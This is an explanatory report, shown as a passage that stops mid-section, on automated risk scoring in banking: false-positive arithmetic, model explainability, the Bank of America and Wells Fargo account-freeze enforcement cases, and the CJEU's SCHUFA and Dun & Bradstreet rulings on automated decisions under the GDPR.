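# Explainability, fairness and human review of automated risk scores in banking and payments

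## How a risk score leads to a refused loan, a blocked payment or a closed account

Banks and payment firms make many decisions about their customers using risk scores, which estimate how likely a customer or transaction is to default, be fraudulent or involve money laundering. A computer model calculates the score from data, and the bank sets a threshold at which it acts, for example by refusing a loan, holding a payment or sending the case to an employee. Lenders have scored borrowers statistically for decades. Banks now also score payments and accounts, often with models far more complex than the old scorecards. A mistake can leave an honest person without a loan, access to their wages or a bank account. Regulators, courts and banks disagree about how many of these decisions a bank may fully automate, what reasons it must give the customer, and how to tell whether the errors fall unfairly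 on some groups.

### From data to action

Fraudsters apply for bank accounts online under stolen or invented identities, then run the credit line up to the limit or use the account to receive illicit payments. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes the data that one large consumer bank held on online account applications. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, and they released artificial records modelled on the bank's real ones, with thirty inputs per application. Applicants supply some inputs, such as their employment status. The bank derives others, such as whether the phone number is valid or how often applications come from the same postcode.

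The bank first checks each application against a few fixed rules. It offers the product only to adult residents of one country, and anti-money laundering (AML) law, which requires banks to know their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity, may forbid it to accept certain people. A model then scores each remaining application using patterns that its developers extracted from past applications whose outcomes the bank already knew. The bank refuses applications that score above a threshold and gives the other applicants an account and a credit card.

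Setting the threshold is a business decision. Only 0.85% to 1.5% of the applications in each month were fraudulent, so overall accuracy is a useless guide. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that, on a similar dataset, a model that labelled every applicant honest would be right almost 99% of the time and catch no fraud. Banks look instead at the share of fraud they catch and the share of honest applicants they wrongly refuse. *FairGBM* (2022), which uses data from a large European bank, caps wrongful refusals at 5% of honest applicants, and *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* says banks usually demand this cap because they fear losing customers. Of 10,000 applications with 1% fraud, 9,900 are honest, so the cap still allows a bank to refuse up to 495 honest applicants while catching at most 100 fraudsters.

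Each of the 495 is a false positive, a legitimate customer or payment that the system flags as risky. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a dataset built on the same artificial applications, warns that such errors can leave a person without a bank account or access to credit. Models trained on these data tend to raise more false alerts for applicants aged 50 and over.

A bank can respond to a risk score by approving or refusing a request, asking for more proof of identity or income, holding a payment, freezing or closing an account, or reporting the customer to the authorities. Some systems use more than one threshold. The method in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) gives each account a score between 0 and 1, clears accounts below a low threshold and flags accounts above a high one. The doubtful cases in between are obvious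 candidates for review by an analyst.

Human review means that a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case. This may happen before the bank acts, or only after the customer complains and the damage has begun. Employees also choose the inputs and the threshold, but they do so without examining the individual customer's case. European law has special rules for solely automated decisions, which have serious effects on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement.

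### What each score predicts, and how its errors come to light

A credit score estimates whether a borrower will fail to repay over months or years. Lenders usually have time to consider a mortgage application, but customers expect an answer on a small loan within minutes. Bad approvals appear in the bank's books as missed payments, but the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Jesus and colleagues call this problem selective labelling and regard it as common across financial services. A lender can therefore consistently misjudge a group of people it refuses without seeing the error in its figures.

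Banks have far less time to act on fraud scores. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, is an extreme case. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail as the basis for a simulation. A Pix payment settles within seconds and the paying bank cannot reverse it, so the bank must decide beforehand whether to let it pass, block it or hold it for human review. A hold can last up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and if no analyst has reviewed the payment by then, it goes through. Attempts to recover the money later mostly fail. In 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned about 9% of the value in accepted claims. In one case from a central bank training course, thieves moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

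Under such deadlines, human review can rarely happen even where a formal process for it exists. In the simulation, 52% of alerts under one fixed rule expired before anyone had dealt with them. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when alerts arrived cut that to 2%.

Banks usually learn of a fraud they missed when the victim complains, sometimes days later. Customers contest 0.030% of all Pix payments, and banks accept the claim for 0.0056% of all Pix payments, or about one in 18,000. These figures exclude unreported fraud. Wrongly blocked payments are harder to detect because the bank cannot observe whether a payment it stopped would have turned out to be fraudulent, so it depends on the customer to complain.

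AML systems look at patterns in account activity, mostly after the money has moved, and the work takes longer. ABA Banking Journal (2020), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, lists the stages: a monitoring system raises an alert, staff review the alert and then the wider case, they document their findings, and the bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Systems of written if-then rules raise most of these alerts. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of them are false positives. Missed cases are the hardest errors to find. Laundering seldom has a victim who reports it to the bank, and a filed report records only a suspicion, so a bank often has little except its own analysts' conclusions to test the system against.

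### A million accounts

Even a good model produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 accounts are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It correctly flags 800 accounts and wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 999,000. About 14% of the 5,795 flagged accounts are fraudulent, and the model misses 200 fraudulent accounts.

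If every flag closes an account, the bank shuts out 4,995 honest customers to remove 800 fraudsters, or more than six honest customers for each fraudster. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the model wrongly flags only one honest account in 200, even though 86% of the closed accounts belong to honest customers.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. Here is the same model, with the same 80% and 0.5%, applied to three different populations of a million accounts:

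| Fraudulent accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |

*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cautions that 20% of the cases in its test data were suspicious, far more than in a working bank, and that a smaller share of the flags would be correct at a realistic rate. A claim about the quality of a bank's alerts therefore means little without the fraud rate.

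Having a person review every flag would take about 4,000 hours, a year's work for two or three analysts. This total is based on time estimates published in May 2020 by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports. According to *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), a note by the law firm Sidley, the bureau allowed about 20 minutes to review a case and 25 minutes to document why a case does not merit a report. At those rates, the 5,795 reviews take 1,932 hours, and documenting the 4,995 cleared cases takes another 2,081. The total excludes the time needed to write reports on the 800 real frauds. If the analysts judge correctly, the bank uses about 48 minutes of staff time for each honest customer who keeps an account.

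Banks think the true figure is much higher. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed its members and estimated 21.41 hours for each report filed, based on 15 responses. If all 800 frauds led to a report, that would mean about 17,100 hours, or the work of ten analysts. The group was responding to a request for estimates of the burden and had an incentive to give a high one. FinCEN was asking the industry whether its own assumptions were right. The time needed for review probably lies between the two figures. Both concern reports to the authorities, so they are only a rough guide to the time needed to review account closures.

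A bank can also reduce the harm each flag causes by asking for another proof of identity instead of closing the account. The request is a nuisance to 4,995 honest customers, but closing their accounts may cause them to miss rent payments.

### Black-box models, interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An analyst with 20 minutes for a case needs to know why the system flagged it, and how fully anyone can explain that depends on the type of model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to trace how each input changed the score. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives two examples. A decision tree works through a series of questions, such as whether income is above a certain level or the address is new, until it reaches an answer. In a generalised additive model, each input adds or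 subtracts its own amount, and the sum gives the score.

People cannot follow how a black-box model turns inputs into a score. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a simple formula is therefore a black box to a bank that buys scores from a vendor and never sees the formula. Simple parts can also add up to a model that is too complicated to follow. Anyone can read a small decision tree, but gradient boosting, which banks commonly use against fraud, adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, which is too many to follow by eye.

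A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a model's output after the model has produced it. Shapley values divide a score among the inputs, so a lender can see how much came from income and how much from credit history. A method called LIME slightly alters the inputs of one case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

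Rudin objects to all of these partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, the bank could use it instead of the model, so any explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. An explanation may also predict the model's outputs correctly using inputs the model ignores. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model might rely on age and past convictions and never use race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation that named race could predict the model's output well and still misdescribe how the model works. A refused borrower who receives a reason of that sort may spend a year trying to fix something that played no part in the refusal.

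Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept much of this and add that, with some methods, small changes in the data produce very different explanations. They would still let banks use complex models that perform better, provided the safeguards are adequate, whereas Rudin would use interpretable models for any decision this serious.

### Who needs an explanation

*Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, an article from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), suggests that how much explanation is enough may depend on the use and on who is asking. Jung and Bracke (2019), of the Bank of England and the FCA respectively, examined this by training a machine learning model on 6 million UK mortgages to predict default and then asking what different people would want to know about the model.

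A customer wants to know the reasons for a particular decision, such as a high interest rate, and what they could change. For one borrower in the mortgage data, the reason might be the price of the house. US lenders explain decisions with reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered a person's score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual may be more useful to a lay person, for instance that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. Fraud and money-laundering decisions are harder to explain, because a full answer to an honest customer also shows fraudsters how to avoid detection.

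The analyst needs the evidence in the file, including the payments and device involved and how the activity differed from the customer's habits. Analysts also learn information that was not in the data. For example, a customer may explain that a large deposit came from the sale of a house, and the analyst must then decide how far that should lower the estimated risk. Rudin argues that such adjustments are very difficult with a black box, because nobody can see what the score already takes into account.

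A validator critically checks a model's design, results and continuing performance, and should be independent of the people who built it. Explanations of single cases are too narrow for this job. Jung and Bracke averaged thousands of them to find which factors influenced the mortgage model's predictions in general. The age of the mortgage had the most influence, as it did in a simpler model they used for comparison, and the other main factors were largely the same in both. But as interest rates rose, predicted default rose in a straight line in the simple model and moved up and down in the complex one. A validator can extend the straight line to an interest rate of 10%, which is outside the range of the data, but somebody has to test the complex model at that rate to find out how it behaves.

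Supervisors ask more broadly whether the bank's managers understand the model well enough to answer for it. They will want its assumptions and limits in writing, and evidence that someone has challenged them. A court starts from one person's complaint and asks whether the decision was lawful. It needs a record of the inputs, the score, the threshold, what the bank told the customer, and whether any employee could have decided otherwise. A chart of the model's average behaviour would not be enough.

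### The laws that apply, and how far banks automate

Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell writes in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated Banks* (2023) that the use of an automated system helps to determine which laws apply. A bank that uses a risk score to refuse a loan is subject to consumer credit and discrimination law. Blocking a payment falls under payment rules, such as Brazil's limit on holds. If the bank closes an account over suspected laundering, anti-money-laundering law applies and can restrict what the bank may tell the customer. In the EU, data protection law applies in all three cases and gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

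Banks automate small and fast decisions most. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises. In its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks reported that they often automate small retail loans, while in other lending the models support human decisions. For credit scoring, four banks said the model supports decisions without making them, one said staff manually review the model's decisions, one said there was no human in the loop, and three gave some other answer. For fraud detection, five reported manual review and four a supporting role. The ECB did not assess the banks' answers, and the banks used "human in the loop" to mean different things. At some, it meant only that an employee would explain a credit decision to a customer who asked. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, the supervisors' summary of the workshops,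 warn against generalising from so small a sample, and note that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reach results.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the full set of questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of firms use AI. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expect to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

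Bankers expect this restraint to fade. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In it, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, and 63% said they would use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one. SAS and Microsoft sell such systems, so the survey may overstate the enthusiasm, but the FCA's *The Mills Review* also describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The low British figures also concern only agents, and a conventional fraud filter can block a payment or freeze an account without an agent as soon as a score crosses the threshold.

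## Accounts frozen by automatic fraud filters: Bank of America and Wells Fargo

A bank can freeze many accounts by mistake without using a sophisticated model. In September 2020, Bank of America began using a filter with three fixed conditions to reject customers' reports of theft and freeze their accounts. For years, Wells Fargo had frozen all of a customer's accounts when an automated system flagged one deposit as suspicious. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, acted against both banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own order against Bank of America.

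### A filter in place of an investigation

Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards, and during the pandemic thieves took money from many of these cards. A customer can report a withdrawal they did not make in what US law calls a notice of error. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank describes how it handled these notices until late September 2020. The bank might compare the place of the withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, check footage from its own cash machines, or contact the customer.

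Claims surged over the summer of 2020, and from 28 September the bank ran them through the new filter. If a claim met any of the three conditions, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, skipped the earlier checks and froze the account.

Californian cardholders later sued over the first condition, which covered PIN withdrawals where the customer said that someone else had obtained the PIN. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), any claim about a cash machine withdrawal triggered this condition. The filter therefore rejected every such claim, true or false, so the proportion of honest people among those it rejected was the same as among everyone who reported a cash machine withdrawal.

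The California benefit cards had only a magnetic stripe, which the cardholders say left them open to copying. If so, the use of a PIN is weaker evidence that the customer made the withdrawal. Bank of America had been putting chips in its other debit cards since 2014, and the benefit cards got them in July 2021. The bank says its contract with the state did not provide for chips on the benefit cards.

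The court's account of Lindsay McClure's case shows what the bank stopped checking. In November 2020, someone in Los Angeles withdrew $1,003 from her account while she was in El Cajon, about 127 miles away. She reported it at once and pointed out the distance. The bank's rejection letter was dated one business day after she filed her claim.

The bank also applied the filter to old claims. The CFPB found more than 11,000 cases in California in which the bank had investigated a claim, given the customer a permanent credit and told them it was permanent, and then taken the money back. Kuang Ting Chong lost a $1,000 credit this way. The reversal left his account overdrawn, and his next benefit payments went towards the debt. The bank restored the money in December 2020, after he had sued and 143 days after he first reported the theft.

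The CFPB counted about 188,000 notices of error from customers whose claims the bank had wrongly rejected based on the filter alone. The order does not include the number of false claims that the filter correctly stopped, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it. It does show that the bank expected mistakes. In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable."

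### How customers tried to undo a freeze

A customer with a frozen account could not spend the benefits in it or receive new ones. In California, the letters rejecting claims did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, though some customers never got one. Candace Koole had $8.37 left when she reported the theft of $8,760 on 30 December, and her account stayed frozen for 77 days.

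The rejection letter offered a form of appeal: customers could ask the bank to reopen the claim, submit their own documents and request any documents behind the decision. But the letter's only explanation was that the bank suspected fraud, so customers had little idea what to rebut. They also had to get through by phone, because they could not file a claim online or at a branch. The average wait to reach the department that took claims was nearly two hours in May and June 2020 and more than an hour between September and December. Azuri Moon spent about eleven hours on calls over four days before reaching anyone who could take his claim.

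Winning the claim did not necessarily unfreeze the account. McClure got her $1,003 back in January 2021 but could not use it until the freeze ended two weeks later. Until March 2021, the bank generally told Californians to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department, not the bank. The department was overwhelmed even before the filter began. In July 2020 it had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August 2020 it was answering and resolving 1% of calls. Bank of America was in constant contact with the department but did not tell it about the filter beforehand. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the press.

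The CFPB reports that customers went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

### The duties the bank breached

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank that receives a notice of error must investigate, decide whether an error occurred and report the result within ten business days. It can take up to 45 days if it credits the customer with the disputed sum in the meantime, and up to 90 for some transactions, though not for cash machine withdrawals. It may reject the claim only after a good-faith investigation and with a reasonable basis for believing there was no error. Regulation E, which implements the Act, requires the bank at least to review its own records. If the dispute continues, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer. The filter in effect shifted that burden to customers,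 who lost unless they could get the bank to look again.

The CFPB also relied on the federal ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Freezing people's benefits clearly caused substantial injury, and customers could not avoid it while the bank was sending them to an agency that rarely answered the phone. The order has only one sentence on whether benefits to customers or competition outweighed the injury, and no estimate of the fraud prevented. The CFPB would probably have had to say more in a contested case. It called the reversal of old credits abusive, a separate legal category, because the bank took unreasonable advantage of people who had no way to protect themselves.

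The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC fined it $125 million for violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices (OCC, 2022). The bank also had to repay the claims it had wrongly rejected, pay each customer a lump sum for the harm the freeze caused, and let an independent administrator consider claims for larger losses. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* case page puts the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

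The CFPB's order forbids Bank of America from rejecting a notice of error or freezing a benefit card solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all relevant information and generally let Californians prove their identity to the bank itself, including at branches. According to Reg Report's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022), the OCC's order required a committee to oversee the benefit cards.

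### The fraud the bank faced

Bank of America faced real fraud on a large scale. In a court filing quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, it called the episode "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history." A bank witness cited the California State Auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims as of January 2021. Some people obtained benefits they had no right to, others falsely reported thefts to collect the same money twice, and instructions circulated on YouTube. The state decided who was eligible for benefits, and the bank says it sent customers to the state agency because it thought the agency could better verify their identities. It also argues that any measure against fraud will inconvenience some honest people.

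Regulators can act against banks for stopping too little fraud as well as for freezing too many accounts. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and the operator of the payment network Zelle for failing to control fraud on the network. It dropped the case in March 2025, according to *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026) by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund.

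Still, proper investigation was probably possible. If each of the 188,000 wrongly rejected claims needed four hours of work, which is a guess, the total would be 752,000 hours, or about 520 full-time investigators over the 36 weeks in which the bank relied on the filter. The true number would be higher, because investigators would also have had to look at the false claims. Hiring and training so many people at short notice during a pandemic would have been hard, but the bank had $2.5 trillion in assets. It could also have kept the filter to decide which claims to investigate first.

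The surge in fraud is a better defence of the filter than of the freezes that followed. It may explain why the bank delayed paying suspicious claims, but not why letters did not mention the freeze or why the bank took back money from customers whose claims it had already investigated.

### Wells Fargo: freezing everything over one deposit

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, from at least 2011 until October 2016 the bank used an automated system that flagged accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, such as a forged cheque. Relying largely on this system, the bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers could not access any of their money until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance, which took at least two weeks on average.

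The freezes affected more than a million Wells Fargo customers. The bank agreed to pay them over $160 million, with a minimum of $150 each, so the average payment was probably not much above the minimum. That is modest compensation for anyone who missed a rent payment. The CFPB announced a total of $3.7 billion, including a $1.7 billion fine, but most of the order concerned car loans, mortgages and fees, and the CFPB did not set a separate fine for the freezes.

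The bank froze the accounts on its own suspicion, not a customer's report, so the duty to investigate reported errors played no part. The CFPB found the freezes unfair. The bank could have held only the suspicious deposit and left the customer's wages and savings alone. The order requires such a hold, or another restriction short of a full freeze, where it is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud, but still allows a full freeze where the circumstances justify one.

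On this reasoning, the system's accuracy hardly matters. Even if every deposit it flagged had been fraudulent, a customer who deposited a forged cheque in good faith would still have lost access to their legitimate money.

Wells Fargo (2022) said that most of the matters in the settlement had been outstanding for several years and that the CFPB had acknowledged the bank's faster corrective work since 2020. The bank had stopped the blanket freezes well before the order. Like Bank of America, it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

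### Was the model too opaque, too crude or too powerful?

Bank of America's filter consisted of three if-then conditions that any employee could follow. Anyone in the bank could have predicted that it would reject the claim of a customer who reported a stolen PIN. Rules like these are easier to audit than complex models, but a simple filter can do as much harm as an opaque one if the bank acts on its results without human review. Bank of America understood its rule and applied it anyway, and tens of thousands of people lost access to their income.

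Many customers did not know what had triggered the rejection, and the bank's agents told some that the state had frozen their accounts. This secrecy made the freezes last longer, because people spent weeks pursuing the wrong organisation. Even a perfect explanation, however, would not have returned anyone's money. A letter saying "we rejected your claim because it concerned a cash withdrawal made with a PIN" would have been accurate but useless to the customer, though perhaps useful to a lawyer.

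The filter's crudeness matters more. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* criticised its "simple set of flags" for setting a low bar for a freeze. A model that took account of where customers lived and how they usually spent money would probably have spared people like McClure. It would still have made mistakes, though, and might have rejected many honest claims, depending on how common fraud was. The CFPB ordered the bank to stop relying on a filter alone, but did not order it to build a better filter or explain the old one.

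In March 2021, the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity to the bank. It still rejected claims with the same filter, which was no more accurate than before, but customers now had a workable way to regain access to their benefits. However, Koole's account stayed blocked until 5 April and Moon's until 15 April.

Bank of America's main fault was that it did not investigate and offered no appeal that worked in time, while Wells Fargo's was that it acted too severely. The Wells Fargo case also shows why human review should not be treated as a cure, since the system flagged accounts "for employee review" and a million customers still lost access to their money. The order does not specify what the employees checked or whether they could choose a milder measure. If the normal practice was to freeze the whole account, a reviewer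 who correctly judged a deposit suspicious would have caused the same harm as an automatic freeze.

Neither settlement resolves whether software alone could carry out a reasonable investigation. Bank of America's was an easy case because its filter ignored almost everything in the customer's file. A system that compared locations, examined past transactions and questioned the customer would be harder to reject as unreasonable. The ban on relying solely on a filter applies only to Bank of America's benefit cards, and a settlement does not bind other banks as a court ruling might.

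### What has happened to the orders

Wells Fargo (2025) announced on 28 January 2025 that its CFPB order had ended, about two years after it began. The order was set to last at most three years and could end earlier once the bank had done the promised work.

The OCC ended its Bank of America order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The OCC says it ends orders when a bank has complied, when the remaining terms have become outdated, or when it moves them into a new action (OCC, 2026), so a termination does not prove that the bank met every term. The CFPB's order against Bank of America is due to run until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early. Protect Borrowers, the Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund did not list it among the terminated orders in their July 2026 memorandum.

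In a similar case that ended sooner, the CFPB penalised U.S. Bank in December 2023 for freezing people's benefit cards on suspicion of fraud without giving them an adequate way to prove their identity and regain access. The agency terminated that order in September 2025. According to Orrick's *CFPB terminates four consent orders against national banks, one against lender* (2025), the bank had by then paid its $15 million fine and the required redress, and had made changes to prevent a repeat.

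According to the three advocacy groups, the CFPB under the Trump administration has dropped 23 pending cases, ended or weakened the orders in at least 23 settled cases, and brought only one new case. The groups campaign against these changes, and some of the banks had already met their obligations under those orders, but the fall in new cases is hard to dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* links the terminations to the agency's wish to clear its caseload before expected staff cuts.

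The duty to investigate errors remains law, and customers can enforce it themselves. On 18 August 2026 the federal court in California refused to throw out the cardholders' case against Bank of America, which covers more than 100,000 people. Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports that the claims going to trial include breach of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and negligence. In June the bank had asked the court to break up the classes. Perera's *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (2026) reports the bank's argument that new evidence of benefit fraud made a joint trial impossible. The August ruling does not find the bank liable. But it lets the cardholders seek triple and punitive damages, which depend partly on whether the bank acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the filter, according to *Federal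 District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Altshuler Berzon.

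## When a credit score counts as an automated decision: the SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet judgments

The order against Bank of America stopped one bank from relying solely on an automated filter for one kind of card. The European Union applies a similar restriction to almost any organisation that handles personal data. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions that software may make about people by itself. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued that the article did not apply to it because it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, rejected that argument in 2023. In 2025, the court ruled on how much a company must explain to a person it has scored.

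### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions for this right to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Automated processing includes profiling, the GDPR's term for using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances or reliability.

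The CJEU read the phrase "right not to be subject" as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the customer objects. A bank with no exception to rely on therefore breaks the law with its first automatic refusal.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision about a person if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that answers small loan applications within minutes will usually rely on the contract exception, but automation may not be necessary if an employee could review the application by the next day. Consent is a weak basis if the applicant cannot get the loan without giving it. Authorisation by law suits fraud checks, which the preamble gives as an example, and the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation has its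 own rule on human intervention.

A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. The CJEU held that these safeguards must include the same rights, along with sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. People use these rights after the decision, so a bank with a valid exception may refuse applicants automatically as long as someone reviews the cases of those who ask.

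An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, religion or health, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duties to keep data accurate and to use no more of it than the purpose requires.

A company can also avoid the prohibition by involving a person in the decision. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 rule out token involvement and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who confirms 200 refusals an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, would be unlikely to meet this standard.

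### SCHUFA: the score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private company that sells lenders information about consumers. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. A lender turned down the claimant, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and added that its clients decided whether to lend.

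OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, which established the score's effect on the borrower. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the score counted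 as a decision because of this finding of fact.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the borrower, since it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because banks generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores. Any two companies could then escape the rules by having one calculate the score and the other act on it.

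The judgment does not quantify "strongly". Suppose bank A refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is below a certain level. Bank B considers the same score alongside income, rent and its own records, and refuses 40 of the 100. The score is almost certainly a decision when the agency sends it to bank A, but probably not when it goes to bank B. An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its clients use the score, which it may not know. It could make lenders promise not to rely mainly on the score, but that would give it little protection if their refusals still closely matched the score.

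A credit score can count as an automated decision even if a loan officer signs the refusal. The Court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, so a score that the officer nearly always follows still counts.

A score that counts as a decision needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception fits a credit agency poorly, because the borrower is seeking a contract with the lender, not the agency. The Wiesbaden court thought that the only provision of German law that could authorise SCHUFA's scoring was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores calculated from addresses alone. But Paragraph 31 regulates the use of scores, not their calculation, and the court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but warned that SCHUFA would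 be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis. The judgment therefore did not ban credit scoring, and it left open whether OQ's score was lawful.

The Court considered only credit agencies' scores of a person's ability to pay. Its reasoning seems to apply equally to a vendor of fraud scores if banks block nearly every payment the vendor rates as high-risk, but no ruling yet confirms this.

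### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it has made an automated decision about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide this information without being asked. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a person could demand an explanation of their own result or only a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation" only in its preamble, which is not binding in itself.

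The Dun & Bradstreet case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It provided no further information after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

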